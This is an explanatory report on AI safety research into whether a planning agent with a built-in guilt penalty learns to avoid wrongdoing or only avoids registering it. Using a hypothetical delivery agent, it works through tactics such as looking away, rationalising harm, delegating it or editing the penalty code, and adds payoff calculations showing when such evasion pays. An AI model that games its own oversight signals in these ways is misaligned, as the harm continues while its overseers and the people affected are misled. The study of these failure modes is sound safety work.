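# Whether a Planning Agent with Built-In Guilt Learns to Avoid the Guilt or the Wrongdoing

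## How a planning agent with built-in guilt works

Built-in guilt is a proposed safety feature for artificial intelligence. Designers would give a system a penalty whenever it registers that it has wronged someone, hoping this would restrain it much as guilt restrains people. The proposal is part of research on brain-like artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning hypothetical machines that could do the whole range of human intellectual work using learning algorithms similar to the brain's. Such a machine would learn from experience what triggers the penalty and plan to avoid it. It could do this either by no longer doing wrong or by continuing to do wrong without registering it. Which of these it would learn is an open question, and the answer depends on how the parts of the agent work together.

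Suppose an AI system plans and drives deliveries for a country shop. Its shortest route to one village crosses a field and ruins a farmer's crop, while a longer road goes around the field. The system has a guilt signal, a built-in negative reward that fires when the agent registers that it has wronged someone or that someone it cares about blames it. Here the signal fires when the agent registers the farmer's loss, which might happen because its cameras pick up the flattened rows, the farmer calls the shop to complain, or the agent works out from a map that it must have driven over the crop. The trigger detector is the mechanism that determines, from the agent's senses or thoughts, whether the guilt signal fires. "Guilt" and "cares about" describe what these parts do, and the question does not depend on whether a machine would feel anything.

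### Reward, value and planning

The delivery agent uses reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from numerical scores called rewards. Programmers write the code that issues these scores, called the reward function. A parcel that arrives on time might earn the delivery agent a positive reward, while the guilt signal gives it a negative reward, or penalty. The agent's preferences develop from the reward function. For example, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes writes in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* that MuZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, would produce random outputs for ever if its reward function always returned zero.

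An agent that learned only by trial and error would have to cross the field and receive the penalty before it changed how it drove. A model-based agent also has a world model, a learned model of how things are and what its actions will lead to. The delivery agent's world model might predict that wheels on wet soil will crush young wheat, and that a farmer who finds crushed wheat will ring the shop, even if neither has happened yet. The agent's planner uses such predictions to compare possible actions or thoughts.

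No planner can trace every consequence to its end, so it also relies on a value function: a learned estimate of how much future reward a state, plan or thought leads to. A chess player who judges a position to be promising without calculating through to checkmate does something similar. The standard way to learn such estimates is temporal-difference learning, which corrects each estimate in the light of the one that comes just after it. Suppose the agent moves from state s to state s′ and receives reward r on the way. It then updates V(s), its estimate for the first state:

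V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γ V(s′) − V(s) ]

The part in brackets is the temporal-difference error, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the previous estimate for s. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much each error changes the estimate. The discount factor γ, also between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones. With enough experience, V(s) settles near the discounted sum of the rewards that usually follow s.

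Under this rule, a penalty spreads backwards through the events that lead up to it. On its first trip, the delivery agent turns off the road, crosses the field and then receives a call from the farmer. The guilt signal fires when the call comes in, r is negative on that step, and the estimate for being in the field drops. On the next trip, the estimate for turning off the road drops too, because turning off leads to the field, which now has a low value. After enough trips, the plan to take the short route has a low value before the van leaves the shop. A world model can speed this up, because the planner can evaluate trips it has only simulated. When a forecast of the guilt signal affects a choice before the signal fires, the agent is acting on anticipated guilt. The crop affects the estimates only through r, and so only if the trigger detector registers the loss.

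### Byrnes's model of the brain

According to an essay in the magazine Asterisk, the responses of some dopamine neurons closely parallel the temporal-difference error, and this has made reinforcement learning a useful framework for neuroscience. Byrnes builds on this framework in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), which divides the brain into two parts. The learning part, mainly the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, starts with random settings and acquires all its knowledge within a lifetime. It comes to hold the world model, the value function and the planner. The hardwired part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, runs circuits specified by the genome. It triggers reflexes and issues rewards based on dozens of innate drives, such as negative reward for pain and positive reward for eating when hungry.

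The division raises what cognitive scientists call the symbol grounding problem, which is how an innate circuit can react to a learned concept. A person's concept of a ruined crop is a pattern of activity learned by the cortex, and the genome cannot specify in advance which neurons will carry it. The Asterisk essay gives the example of blundering in front of a scientist one admires. Much of the sting comes from the hardwired part of the brain, even though that part has no representation of scientists or professional respect.

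Byrnes proposes that a set of learned predictors, which he also calls Thought Assessors, links the two parts. Each one uses activity in the learning part to predict one particular signal in the hardwired part, and the true signal arrives a moment later and corrects the prediction. For example, the brainstem contains a crude detector for skittering shapes, which sets off a jolt of arousal. A predictor for arousal trains on those episodes, and whatever concepts were active at the time, such as the word "spider" or a certain corner of the basement, come to drive its output. That output can then set off the reaction by itself, so a person can feel the jolt on hearing that a spider is behind them, without seeing it.

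Byrnes supposes that the brain has hundreds or thousands of these predictors, for signals such as goosebumps and crying. One of them predicts how good or bad a thought is overall, and this is roughly the value function. The hardwired part combines all the predictions with its own information, such as hunger or pain, and either accepts the learned estimate or overrides it. A thought can trigger a reward even when no event accompanies it. A thought that scores well persists and can start to control behaviour, while one that scores badly is replaced by another. On this account, much of decision-making consists of comparing thoughts in sequence. In the delivery agent, "cut across the field" would come up first, score badly because of the farmer, and be replaced by "take the road".

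A trigger detector on this pattern would be partly learned. A fixed circuit would issue the penalty, but it would get its evidence of a farmer's loss from predictors that depend on the agent's experience.

All of this is a hypothesis. Byrnes is most confident in the division between innate detectors and predictors, and much less confident in the specific circuits for social drives, which he describes as oversimplified at best. The Asterisk essay is sympathetic to the theory but calls it "far from validated in its details". As evidence for the theory, it cites a 2023 finding by Fei Chen and colleagues that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. This is what one would expect if specialised machinery evolved there, but it does not test the predictors. Byrnes lists most evolutionary psychologists, including Steven Pinker, as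 opponents of the theory's starting point, that the cortex learns from scratch.

No one has built a brain-like AGI of this kind either. Today's language models get much of their behavior from imitating human writing. *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), also by Byrnes, gives this as the reason they behave to some extent as if they cared about approval. A chatbot's apology is therefore poor evidence about what a guilt signal in a reward function would do.

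### Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward

Guilt concerns other people, so the hardwired part needs some information about how they feel. In Byrnes's sketch, innate detectors for faces, voices and gait send a signal when another person is present or in mind. The signal cuts off attention to one's own bodily feelings for a fraction of a second. Any concept of a feeling active at that moment relates to the other person, so predictors trained on one's own pleasure and distress respond to theirs. The sign of the reaction depends on whether the other person counts as a friend or an enemy. Its strength depends on how much physiological arousal that person provokes, which is why a boss's displeasure weighs more than a neighbour's.

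In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes divides this circuit's output into several streams of reward. Sympathy Reward is positive when a friend or someone you admire seems to feel pleasure, and negative when that person seems to suffer. Approval Reward comes from the same circuit when the other person is also thinking about you. It is positive when a friend seems pleased with you or what you are doing, and negative when the friend seems displeased. The circuit can produce both because some of the moments that activate it most strongly, such as eye contact, occur when the other person's attention is on you. The signs flip for enemies, so the circuit rewards their suffering and makes picking fights attractive. Byrnes would prefer to leave this response to enemies out of a machine.

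*Social drives 2* (2025) uses Approval Reward to explain why people seek credit, avoid blame, and follow the norms of people they look up to. Byrnes also uses it to explain pride. A person who imagines how an admired friend would see them gets a faint version of the friend's real approval, and can get it many times a day, even when alone.

Byrnes names no separate reward for guilt, so the claim that everyday guilt draws on both streams is inferred from his descriptions. He comes closest to discussing guilt in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, a chapter of his introductory series. The guilt he describes there comes from Approval Reward, since he feels it when a friend is disappointed in him, and especially when he imagines the friend's disappointment.

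Guilt over a ruined crop also involves sympathy. If the farmer never learned who flattened the wheat and blamed stray cattle, a decent driver would still feel bad about the farmer's loss, and Sympathy Reward accounts for this. But the driver would feel much the same distress, without guilt, if hail had flattened the field. Sympathy does not account for the driver having caused the damage. Approval Reward partly does, since the driver can imagine how the farmer would look at them if the truth came out. But disapproval alone is not guilt either, since a teenager can wince at a friend's scorn for the wrong jeans without having wronged anyone.

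The definition of the guilt signal reflects this mixture. Its first half, having wronged someone, requires something like sympathy and a record of who caused the harm. Neither of Byrnes's rewards contains such a record, so engineers who wanted a guilt signal would have to add one. The second half, being blamed by someone the agent cares about, is close to negative Approval Reward.

### Why anyone would build such drives into an AGI

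Byrnes expects that a brain-like AGI without social drives would pursue whatever its reward function scores, indifferent to human welfare and willing to lie when lying raises its score. He argues for adding such drives in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026). Some humans act in ways that lead to good outcomes, so a machine with sufficiently human-like motives presumably could too. A cruder remedy would have a supervisor press a reward button, unseen, whenever the machine follows the rules. Byrnes argues in *6 reasons* that this would teach the machine to want to be noticed following the rules, while being deceptive underneath.

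The argument for hardwiring the drives is based on continual learning. A brain-like AGI would keep learning for as long as it ran, and its desires would keep changing as it learned. *Social drives 1* defines a desire as a learned concept that was active just before a reward arrived and has come to seem good in itself. A desire lasts only as long as it captures a real pattern in the reward function. If the delivery agent had picked up a concern for crops that no reward supported, further learning would gradually remove it. A built-in drive keeps supplying that support, which is meant to keep the agent's character stable as its knowledge and powers grow. *Endogenous alignment* (2026), an essay that endorses Byrnes's line of research, similarly argues that parents can teach a small child not to hit because the child already has instincts that make such teaching work.

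Byrnes wants both drives because he distrusts either one alone. In a very powerful machine, Sympathy Reward alone would favour maximising pleasure by any available means. His example is a machine that straps everyone to tables on heroin drips. Approval Reward counteracts this through pride in being honest and in respecting what people want for themselves, but alone it could produce a flatterer.

Locking in a machine's present values rules out moral growth and makes the machine brittle when technology and understanding change, but if its values can change, nobody can say what it will want later. Byrnes calls this the value drift dilemma, and he tentatively leans towards letting the values change. A hardwired drive does not remove the dilemma, because its circuit can stay fixed while the learned concepts that trigger it keep changing. Byrnes says nobody knows how to write these drives in code,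 and he expects even the plan he currently favours to fail, though he thinks the alternatives are worse.

He raises the main objection himself, for sympathy with suffering in *Social drives 1* and for disapproval in *Social drives 2*. Applying it to guilt is again an inference. An agent that learns to foresee the guilt signal can also learn to keep it from firing, for example by staying away from the farmer, keeping its cameras off the field or coming to believe that the wheat will recover. The built-in guilt would then have changed what the agent registers, but the van would still cross the field and the farmer would still lose the crop.

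## What counts as preempting guilt

Suppose the delivery agent has crossed the field often enough to foresee the guilt signal. Before its next trip to the village, it has at least six possible responses:

- It can refrain from the wrong by taking the longer road.
- It can cross the field and then repair the harm, for example by reporting the damage so that the shop pays for the wheat.
- It can leave the situation. It might hand the village over to another driver, or keep crossing the field but stay away from the farm, where the farmer would complain.
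- It can look away, by pointing its cameras at the sky while it crosses.
- It can reinterpret the harm, for example by concluding that the wheat will recover.
- It can interfere with the signal, for example by editing the code that issues the penalty.

All six lower the penalty the agent expects, but they affect the farmer very differently. Taking the road saves the wheat, and full payment makes up for its loss. If the agent only points its cameras at the sky, the farmer loses as much as before.

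### Gross's process model

People manage unwelcome emotions in much the same ways, and psychologists call this emotion regulation. In *The Emerging Field of Emotion Regulation*, Gross (1998) sorted its methods into five families, each acting at a different point as an emotion develops. In his process model, a person enters a situation, attends to some part of it, gives that part a meaning, and then responds with feelings, bodily changes and behaviour.

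| Family | What the person does | Example from Gross | Delivery agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation selection | Approaches or avoids people, places or objects | Takes another route to the shop to avoid a neighbour who tells offensive jokes | Takes the road, or stays away from the farmer |
| Situation modification | Changes the situation | Persuades a neighbour to quieten a party | Gets the shop to pay for the wheat |
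| Attentional deployment | Directs attention towards or away from something | An infant looks away from something too stimulating | Points its cameras at the sky |
| Cognitive change | Gives the situation a different meaning | Treats a failure at one goal as a success at another | Concludes that the wheat will recover |
| Response modulation | Acts on the emotional response itself | Takes beta blockers | Edits the penalty code |

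The last row is the loosest match because beta blockers dampen a response the body has already begun, whereas an agent that edits the penalty code in advance prevents every later penalty.

Cognitive change covers the widest range of tactics. Psychologist Jamil Zaki, who applies Gross's model to empathy, describes how an observer can avoid empathizing by deciding that a sufferer is exaggerating, caused the trouble, deserved it, or will end up better off. The delivery agent could reach any of these conclusions about the farmer. *Social drives 1* adds others that would weaken or reverse Sympathy Reward, such as seeing the sufferer as unimportant, as an enemy, or as less than a person.

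Taking the road and avoiding the farmer belong to the same family of responses. An agent that takes the road because crossing the field would trigger the guilt signal is choosing where to go in order to avoid an emotion, and so is an agent that crosses the field but stays away from the farm. Gross's model does not separate decent conduct from indecent conduct, and he did not intend it to. He makes no prior assumption about whether regulating an emotion is good or bad. Judging what the delivery agent has learned also requires looking at what happens to the wheat.

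### Compliance and preemption

Some ways of avoiding guilt serve its purpose. *Forms and Functions of the Self-Conscious Emotions* (Sznycer, 2019) argues that guilt evolved to remedy cases in which someone gave too little weight to the welfare of a person they value. *The Functions of Guilt* (Ent and Baumeister, 2016) describes anticipated guilt as especially useful because it can stop people from damaging a relationship.

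Human guilt mostly protects relationships, though. Ent and Baumeister describe a study in which people wrote about a time when someone made them feel guilty or they made someone else feel guilty. Only one of more than 100 accounts described guilt towards a stranger. The designers of the delivery agent would want the signal to reduce the number of wrongs the agent does to anyone, including strangers, since the farmer may well be one.

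An agent complies when anticipated guilt leads it to give up the wrongdoing, as the guilt signal is meant to make it do. It preempts guilt when it keeps the signal from firing but still does the wrong or allows it. Zaki uses the verb similarly when he writes that regulation can preempt an emotion altogether. In his example, a pedestrian notices a homeless person in a wheelchair 100 feet ahead, foresees sadness or guilt, and crosses the street. Other psychologists use the word in a sense closer to the opposite. In *When third-person perceptions motivate correction*, "preemptive" regulation means behaving well beforehand because one expects to feel guilty otherwise, which this report calls compliance.

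Repair usually comes after the guilt signal has fired. *A Dynamic Model of Guilt* proposes that guilt first makes people hold back, then moves them to act once they have a chance to make amends. An agent that pays for the wheat after registering the loss has therefore neither complied nor preempted anything. Its guilt has worked in the second-best way, by prompting repair. Repair planned in advance is harder to classify. If the farmer agrees beforehand to sell a strip of the field as a track, crossing it wrongs nobody. If the agent plans to send a small sum that stops the farmer from complaining but does not cover the loss, it is preempting the blame.

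The guilt signal alone is not enough to tell whether an agent has complied or preempted. Baumeister, Vohs and colleagues (2007), in *How Emotion Shapes Behavior*, argue that emotions guide behaviour mainly as feedback. A fright near a tiger's lair comes too late to start the escape, but it teaches a person to avoid the area next time. In the same way, people learn to predict how an action will make them feel and choose the feelings they prefer. This process does not favour good conduct as such. Someone can avoid guilt by keeping a promise, or by breaking it and never opening the letter of complaint.

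A formula from research on guilt makes the point precisely. In a trust game, one player hands money to a second player, who then decides how much to send back. *Psychopathic traits are related to diminished guilt aversion and reduced trustworthiness* models the second player's utility, in slightly simplified notation, as

U = (1 − θ) M − θ max(E − S, 0)

Here M is the money the second player keeps, S is the amount sent back, and E is the amount the second player believes the first player expects. The weight θ, between 0 and 1, measures sensitivity to guilt. Anticipated guilt is the shortfall E − S, or zero if there is no shortfall.

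Suppose the second player has 20 coins, believes that the first player expects 10 back, and has a θ of 0.6. Sending back 10 gives a utility of 0.4 × 10 = 4. Sending back 4 gives 0.4 × 16 − 0.6 × 6 = 2.8, so the second player does better by sending 10. But suppose the second player comes to believe, wrongly, that the first player expects only 4. Sending back 4 now causes no anticipated guilt and gives a utility of 6.4. The guilt term is zero both when the second player sends back 10 and when they send back 4 under the convenient belief, but the first player gets 6 fewer coins in the second case.

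The researchers used the formula to measure how strongly people weigh guilt, with E standing for whatever the player believes. The example adds a player who can influence that belief. Anyone monitoring the delivery agent would face a similar ambiguity. A month without penalties could mean that the agent had stopped crossing the field or that it had stopped looking for damage. Penalties might even rise as its conduct improved, if it began to notice damage it used to miss.

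### The full-information test

One way to tell compliance from preemption is to hold the agent's choice fixed and ask whether the guilt signal would fire if the trigger detector received every relevant fact. The agent has preempted the signal if it would fire and has complied if it would not.

Write G(c, i) for the size of the penalty that follows choice c when the detector has information i. The guilt missing from the agent's record is then

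G(c, all the facts) − G(c, the facts it received)

Both terms are zero for the delivery agent that takes the road. For the agent that crosses with its cameras pointed at the sky, the first term is large and the second is zero. In the trust game, the player with the convenient belief has a missing shortfall of 6 coins.

The test has to hold the choice fixed because a better-informed agent might have chosen differently. A driver who could see the wheat might have taken the road, but driving through the field was still wrong. The test also has to use the trigger detector as it was before the agent altered it. Otherwise, an agent that had disabled the penalty or trained itself to regard wheat as worthless could receive every fact about the field without triggering guilt.

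Honest ignorance does not count as preempting guilt. Suppose the agent crosses the field on a snowy night, with no way of knowing that there is young wheat under the snow. The guilt signal would fire if the detector had all the facts, but the agent did nothing to keep it from firing. Preemption requires that the prospect of guilt helped cause the detector to lack those facts. Engineers could test for this by running the same trips in simulation with the penalty switched off. If the agent watches the field when there is no penalty for seeing damage, and looks away when there is one, then the penalty is causing it to look away.

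### Hard cases

Someone who has promised to stop drinking takes a longer way home to avoid passing a bar. This is situation selection, but it is compliance rather than preemption, because the promise remains unbroken and learning more would not make the person feel guilty. Duckworth, Gendler and Gross (2016), in *Situational Strategies for Self-Control*, count such choices as self-control, and give the example of a partygoer who sits far from the drinks. *The Compass of Commitment* likewise describes avoiding temptation in advance as a way of keeping a commitment, alongside resisting it when it arises. But someone else might take the same detour because a friend to whom they owe money drinks at the bar. That is preemption, because the debt remains unpaid and the person would feel guilty if they fully saw the friend's situation.

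A manager who wants to bully some employees into resigning might give the job to a deputy and ask not to hear the details. If the manager would feel guilty on seeing everything the deputy did, the manager has preempted that guilt. Ent and Baumeister note that people can reduce guilt by denying that they were to blame, and delegation makes this easier. The delivery agent could go further if its trigger detector counted only damage done by its own wheels. It could hire a courier to cross the field, receive every fact about the wheat, and still get no penalty. The agent would then pass the test, because the fault lies in what the detector counts as a wrong, and the designers would have to change those criteria.

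Many surgeons seem to feel less sympathy when they cut people open. Zaki cites studies in which surgeons' brains responded less than usual to patients' pain, and others in which physicians' responses to pictures of needles piercing skin were weaker within about a tenth of a second. This is not preemption of guilt, because a surgeon who considers all the relevant facts, including the patient's pain, consent and likely benefit, has nothing to feel guilty about. A separate choice may be different. Zaki also reports that physicians and nurses systematically underestimate patients' pain, and a surgeon who therefore prescribed too little pain relief might well feel guilty on learning how much the patient was suffering. Gross observes that the methods that let medical staff do their work can also help soldiers dehumanise an enemy. The test has to apply to each choice separately, because the same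 dulled response can accompany a justified operation or an unjustified killing.

Whether a nurse who quits from compassion fatigue (exhaustion from caring for people who suffer) is preempting guilt depends partly on what happens to the patients. If a rested colleague takes over, the patients may be better off, and a nurse who saw the whole situation would have no cause for guilt. If nobody takes over and patients go without care, the answer depends on what the nurse owed them. A central assumption of *Anticipated Guilt for Not Helping and Anticipated Warm Glow for Helping* is that guilt can follow from failing to help as well as from doing harm. It would be harsh to call an exhausted nurse's resignation wrong, and if it was not wrong, it was not preemption, even if the nurse resigned to escape painful feelings.

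The nurse's case also shows a weakness in the half of the guilt signal that responds to blame. *Social drives 1* discusses the jokingly named "Copenhagen Interpretation of Ethics", in which observers blame people who get involved with a problem and fail to solve it, but seldom blame those who stay away. Byrnes suggests that people judge who is sympathetic by how they behave up close, and learn little about someone who is absent. A nurse who does nearly everything for a patient may therefore get more blame than one who has left the profession. A machine that learned from such blame could learn that leaving is the surest way to stop the penalties, whether or not it does any good.

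Some people lose guilt that they never deserved. The experiment in *A Dynamic Model of Guilt* gave white participants false feedback that they had reacted with prejudice to Black faces, and they reported more guilt. A participant who later learned that the feedback was false would lose that guilt by gaining information, which is the reverse of preemption. In the formula, the penalty with all the facts would be smaller than the penalty that occurred, so the difference would be negative.

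Survivor guilt shows that the full-information test needs a separate judgement about whether there was a wrong. Ent and Baumeister explain survivor guilt, along with the guilt of employees who keep their jobs while colleagues lose theirs, as a response to resentment that could damage relationships even though nobody is at fault. If a bereaved friend does blame the survivor, the guilt signal would fire even with all the facts, because it responds to blame as well as to wrongdoing. A survivor who avoids that friend keeps the signal from firing but has done no wrong, so the definition of preemption does not apply. The delivery agent would face the same problem if the farmer blamed it for hail damage. It could ignore the farmer's calls without wronging anyone over the crop, but it would also learn that ignoring calls stops the penalty, and the farmer's next complaint might be justified.

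### What the value function can learn

Preempting guilt takes both the value function and the planner. Real or simulated experience raises the value function's estimate for plans in which the agent does the wrong and the guilt signal doesn't fire. The planner then picks those plans because they have the highest estimates. People sometimes say that the value function would learn to preempt guilt, which is wrong if taken literally, because the value function only predicts reward and the planner chooses the plan.

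The value function may be correct when this happens. If crossing the field with the cameras pointed at the sky brings no penalty, an estimate that includes no penalty is accurate, no matter how much wheat the farmer loses.

No part of the agent needs to represent the goal of avoiding guilt, either. Gross places emotion regulation on a continuum from conscious and effortful to unconscious and automatic, and Zaki notes that people can pursue such goals without being aware of them. A foresighted agent might compare two complete plans, one with the cameras on the field and one with them on the sky, and choose the second because its world model predicts no penalty for it. Another agent might never compare the two plans. Each time it thought of the farmer, that thought would score badly and another would replace it, until the agent planned its trips without considering the farmer.

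We can tell what the value function has learned by comparing its estimates for the same wrong with and without detection. Suppose two plans cross the field and flatten the same wheat, but the cameras are watching in only one of them. If the value function gives both plans a low estimate, it has learned to treat crossing the field as bad, and the planner will tend to choose the road. If it gives only the watched plan a low estimate, it has learned to treat getting caught by the agent's own detector as bad, and the planner will tend to cross the field unobserved.

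## The argument that value learning favours avoidance

Five premises together give reason to expect that an agent with built-in guilt would learn to avoid detection rather than wrongdoing:

1. The guilt signal is a negative reward, and it depends on a trigger detector that can miss wrongs.
2. The value function learns to forecast the signal.
3. The agent can influence what the detector registers without refraining from the wrong.
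4. Influencing the detector is sometimes cheaper than refraining.
5. Learning or planning will find a way to do it.

Byrnes's own argument concerns sympathy and takes a different form. In *Social drives 1*, he treats looking away from a suffering friend as the simplest way to escape the displeasure of sympathy, and he wonders why people do it "less than 100% of the time".

### A detector that can miss wrongs

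It is hard to see how designers could build a detector that never misses a wrong. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes challenges readers to write a reward function that would make an AI support human well-being, and offers to explain how an AI could exploit it. An AI rewarded for good feedback could force people to give it, and one penalised for signs of human distress could alter people so that they showed fewer.

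In all these examples, the reward depends on events outside the agent. A guilt signal could instead depend on the agent's thoughts. Byrnes calls this kind of reward "non-behaviorist". An example is the reward of realising, an hour after a confusing remark, that it was a compliment.

This possibility is the best objection to the first premise. If the detector reads the agent's thoughts, the agent gains nothing by pointing its cameras at the sky while it still has the flattened wheat in mind. But the detector misses any harm that the agent has not worked out or does not think about. It also has to recognise the thought of a farmer's loss among all the agent's other thoughts, and in Byrnes's model it does this with learned predictors, which can be wrong.

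### How the agent comes to expect guilt

Suppose the guilt signal gives a penalty of 8, the learning rate α is 0.5, and there is no discounting (γ = 1). On each trip the agent enters the field and then reaches a state in which the crop is ruined. The table shows only the part of each estimate that comes from guilt, and leaves out what the agent earns from deliveries.

| Trip | Guilt signal | Value of "crop ruined" | Value of entering the field |
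|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Fires | −4 | 0 |
| 2 | Fires | −6 | −2 |
| 3 | Fires | −7 | −4 |
| 4 | Silent | −3.5 | −5.5 |
| 5 | Silent | −1.75 | −4.5 |

Each time the signal fires, the estimate for "crop ruined" moves half the remaining distance to −8. The penalty spreads backwards to the estimate for entering the field, which lags one trip behind. If the signal kept firing, both estimates would approach −8.

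On the fourth trip, mud covers the cameras and the farmer is away, so the guilt signal does not fire. The value function does not distinguish this trip from the earlier ones, and its estimate for "crop ruined" rises from −7 to −3.5. After another muddy trip it is −1.75. The estimate for entering the field falls for one more trip, because it is still adjusting to the −7, and then rises too. The agent keeps ruining crops but is losing its aversion to doing so. Byrnes expects any desire to fade in the same way once reward no longer supports it.

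This erosion stops before the estimate reaches zero if the detector still catches some of the harm. If the signal fires on one trip in four, the estimate will hover around −2. Erosion also requires the agent's world model to register that the crop is ruined, perhaps from the route the agent drove, when the detector misses it because it relies on the muddy cameras.

A value function that distinguished the trips would not erode in this way. It would keep an estimate near −8 for damage in plain view and learn one near 0 for damage behind a muddy lens. That may be worse for the farmer, because these estimates lead a planner to choose unwatched crossings.

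If the trouble comes from fitting the value function too closely to the guilt signal, designers could stop updating it before it learns what the detector misses. Byrnes takes this idea seriously in *Perils*, but he thinks stopping all updates after a set time would be too crude, because the agent would keep learning about the world and meet situations its old preferences did not cover. He finds selective pauses more promising and suggests that human compassion already works partly this way.

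This relies on the learned predictors that let people react to a spider they cannot see. *Social drives 1* explains that without them, a person could close their eyes, feel better and eventually learn that unseen spiders are fine. In *Perils*, Byrnes adds that the predictor for other people learns only when someone is physically present. When nobody is there, it keeps working but does not update, so people do not gradually learn that harming an absent friend has no consequences for them.

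A guilt signal built like this would resist erosion, but only while the agent was thinking about the farmer. A victim's presence does not guarantee a response either. A reader commenting on *Perils* objects that for most of history people lived alongside slaves, saw them suffer daily and felt little compassion.

### When preempting guilt pays

The delivery agent influences its detector whenever it steers, aims a camera or decides whether to answer the phone. The third premise is harder to defend when the detector reads the agent's thoughts. The agent has to know where the wheat is to point its cameras at the sky at the right moment, and a plan that includes this knowledge could set off the guilt signal by itself. People face further obstacles, because troubling things can capture their attention and they cannot choose what to believe. But preemption can still be worthwhile if it works often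 enough, even if it sometimes fails.

Suppose that the agent earns 6 by taking the road and 10 by taking the short route across the field. The guilt signal costs it 8. Looking away costs 1, perhaps because a van with its cameras on the sky sometimes clips a gatepost. Let p be the chance that guilt fires even though the agent looked away. It has to cover everything from a glimpse of flattened wheat to a phone call from the farmer a week later. The agent can expect:

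- 6 if it takes the road
- 10 − 8 = 2 if it crosses in the open
- 10 − 1 − 8p = 9 − 8p if it crosses while looking away

Guilt deters the agent from crossing in the open, since that yields 2 and taking the road yields 6. But looking away yields 9 − 8p, which beats taking the road whenever p is below 0.375. If designers respond by doubling the penalty to 16, looking away yields 9 − 16p, and the threshold drops to 0.1875.

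| Chance p that guilt fires anyway | Looking away, guilt costs 8 | Looking away, guilt costs 16 | Taking the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 8.2 | 7.4 | 6 |
| 0.25 | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | −7 | 6 |

The larger penalty changes the agent's choice at p = 0.25 but not at p = 0.1. For the general case, let B be what the wrong earns before any guilt, R what refraining earns, c the cost of keeping the signal from firing, and G the size of the penalty. Preempting guilt beats refraining when B − c − pG is greater than R, or

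p < (B − R − c) / G

A larger G lowers the threshold but never brings it to zero. It also gives an agent that already looks away more reason to get better at it, because cutting p by 0.05 reduces the expected penalty by 0.4 when G is 8 and by 0.8 when G is 16. By contrast, if looking away itself reduced the payoff by 4 or more, it would never beat taking the road, whatever the value of G. The same would be true if a better road raised the payoff for refraining to 9.

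False alarms make preemption more attractive. Suppose the farmer wrongly blames the agent after one in ten of its trips by road. Taking the road is then worth 6 − 0.8 = 5.2 on average, and the threshold for p rises from 0.375 to 0.475. Erosion can even lead the agent to do harm openly again. Once the estimate for "crop ruined" has shrunk to −3.5, a planner that relies on it will value crossing in plain view at 6.5, which is more than the road is worth. It will then flatten more wheat, receive the full penalty and relearn some of its aversion.

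In people, p may seldom fall to zero. In the comments on *Social drives 1*, a reader asked Byrnes about people who feel guilty over wrongs they are confident nobody will discover. He replied that someone can consciously believe this and still have some of the visceral reaction to being found out. A machine might not have this reaction unless its designers built in something similar.

The fourth premise is most open to challenge over how much looking away would disrupt the agent's work. *Intersect between brain mechanisms of conditioned threat, active avoidance, and reward* (Badarnee, Wen and colleagues, 2025) notes that people often stop avoiding a threat when avoidance becomes too burdensome. Someone who stops driving after a crash may start again if the bus makes them late for work. When avoidance is easy, they have little reason to test whether the threat is still real, so they keep avoiding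 it. A delivery agent needs its cameras to drive, and an agent that knows less will generally plan worse. But the premise only requires that a method with little disruption exists in some cases, and an agent with many ways to influence its detector can use whichever disrupts its work least. It might keep its cameras on the field but not connect what they show with the farmer.

### Avoidance learning in animals

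Psychologists have long studied a simpler version of this problem. In a typical experiment, a tone warns a rat that a shock is coming, and the rat can prevent the shock by running to the other side of its box. Rats learn to do this, but early theorists struggled to explain how. *Safety out of control* points out that shocks are absent nearly all the time, so it was unclear how their absence could reinforce anything.

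Orval Mowrer's proposed solution was two-factor theory. First, the rat learns to fear the tone because shocks follow it. Then the rat runs, the tone stops, and the relief reinforces running. *Avoidance learning* (Krypotos, Effting and colleagues, 2015) reports that Mowrer regarded the missing shock as a by-product of the rat's escape from the tone.

If guilt worked like this, relief would reinforce whatever removed the reminder of a wrong. For the delivery agent, the sight of the field plays the same role as the tone. Taking the road and pointing the cameras at the sky would both bring relief, because both remove that sight, but only taking the road saves the wheat.

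Krypotos and colleagues describe an experiment that posed a problem for two-factor theory. Richard Solomon and colleagues trained dogs to jump a barrier when they heard a buzzer that had preceded shocks. They then played the buzzer repeatedly without shocks, which normally reduces fear, but the dogs kept jumping long after the last shock. Other evidence suggests that avoidance can outlast fear. *On the role of subsecond dopamine release in conditioned avoidance* cites Solomon's remark that animals "learn to relax" in the presence of the warning signal. It also describes an experiment in which a warning signal interrupted rats' work for food less after 27 avoidance trials than after shorter training.

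Actor-critic models can explain how avoidance continues without fear. They divide learning between a critic, which estimates how good each state is, and an actor, which learns what to do. The critic is a value function like the delivery agent's. *Absence of "Warm-Up" during Active Avoidance Learning in a Rat Model* notes that these models combine parts of two-factor theory with theories in which animals choose by the outcomes they expect. According to *Safety out of control*, the critic first learns that the warning state is bad. When the animal then responds and no shock follows, the outcome is better than the critic predicted, and this positive error trains the actor to repeat the response.

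The same arithmetic applies to the delivery agent. Suppose its estimate for entering the field is −4, and it looks away and gets no guilt penalty. Ignoring the small negative reward for looking away, the temporal-difference error is 0 − (−4) = 4. This strengthens the habit of looking away, and the critic's estimate rises to −2. On the next two trips the errors are 2 and 1, and they soon approach zero. An error of zero doesn't strengthen or weaken the habit, so the agent keeps looking away even though it no longer expects any guilt.

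Planning can produce the same persistence. Krypotos and colleagues also describe a theory by Martin Seligman and James Johnston, in which an animal expects a shock if it stays put, expects none if it jumps, and prefers not to be shocked. A planner with a world model would choose similarly. A dog that always jumps never finds out what would happen if it stayed.

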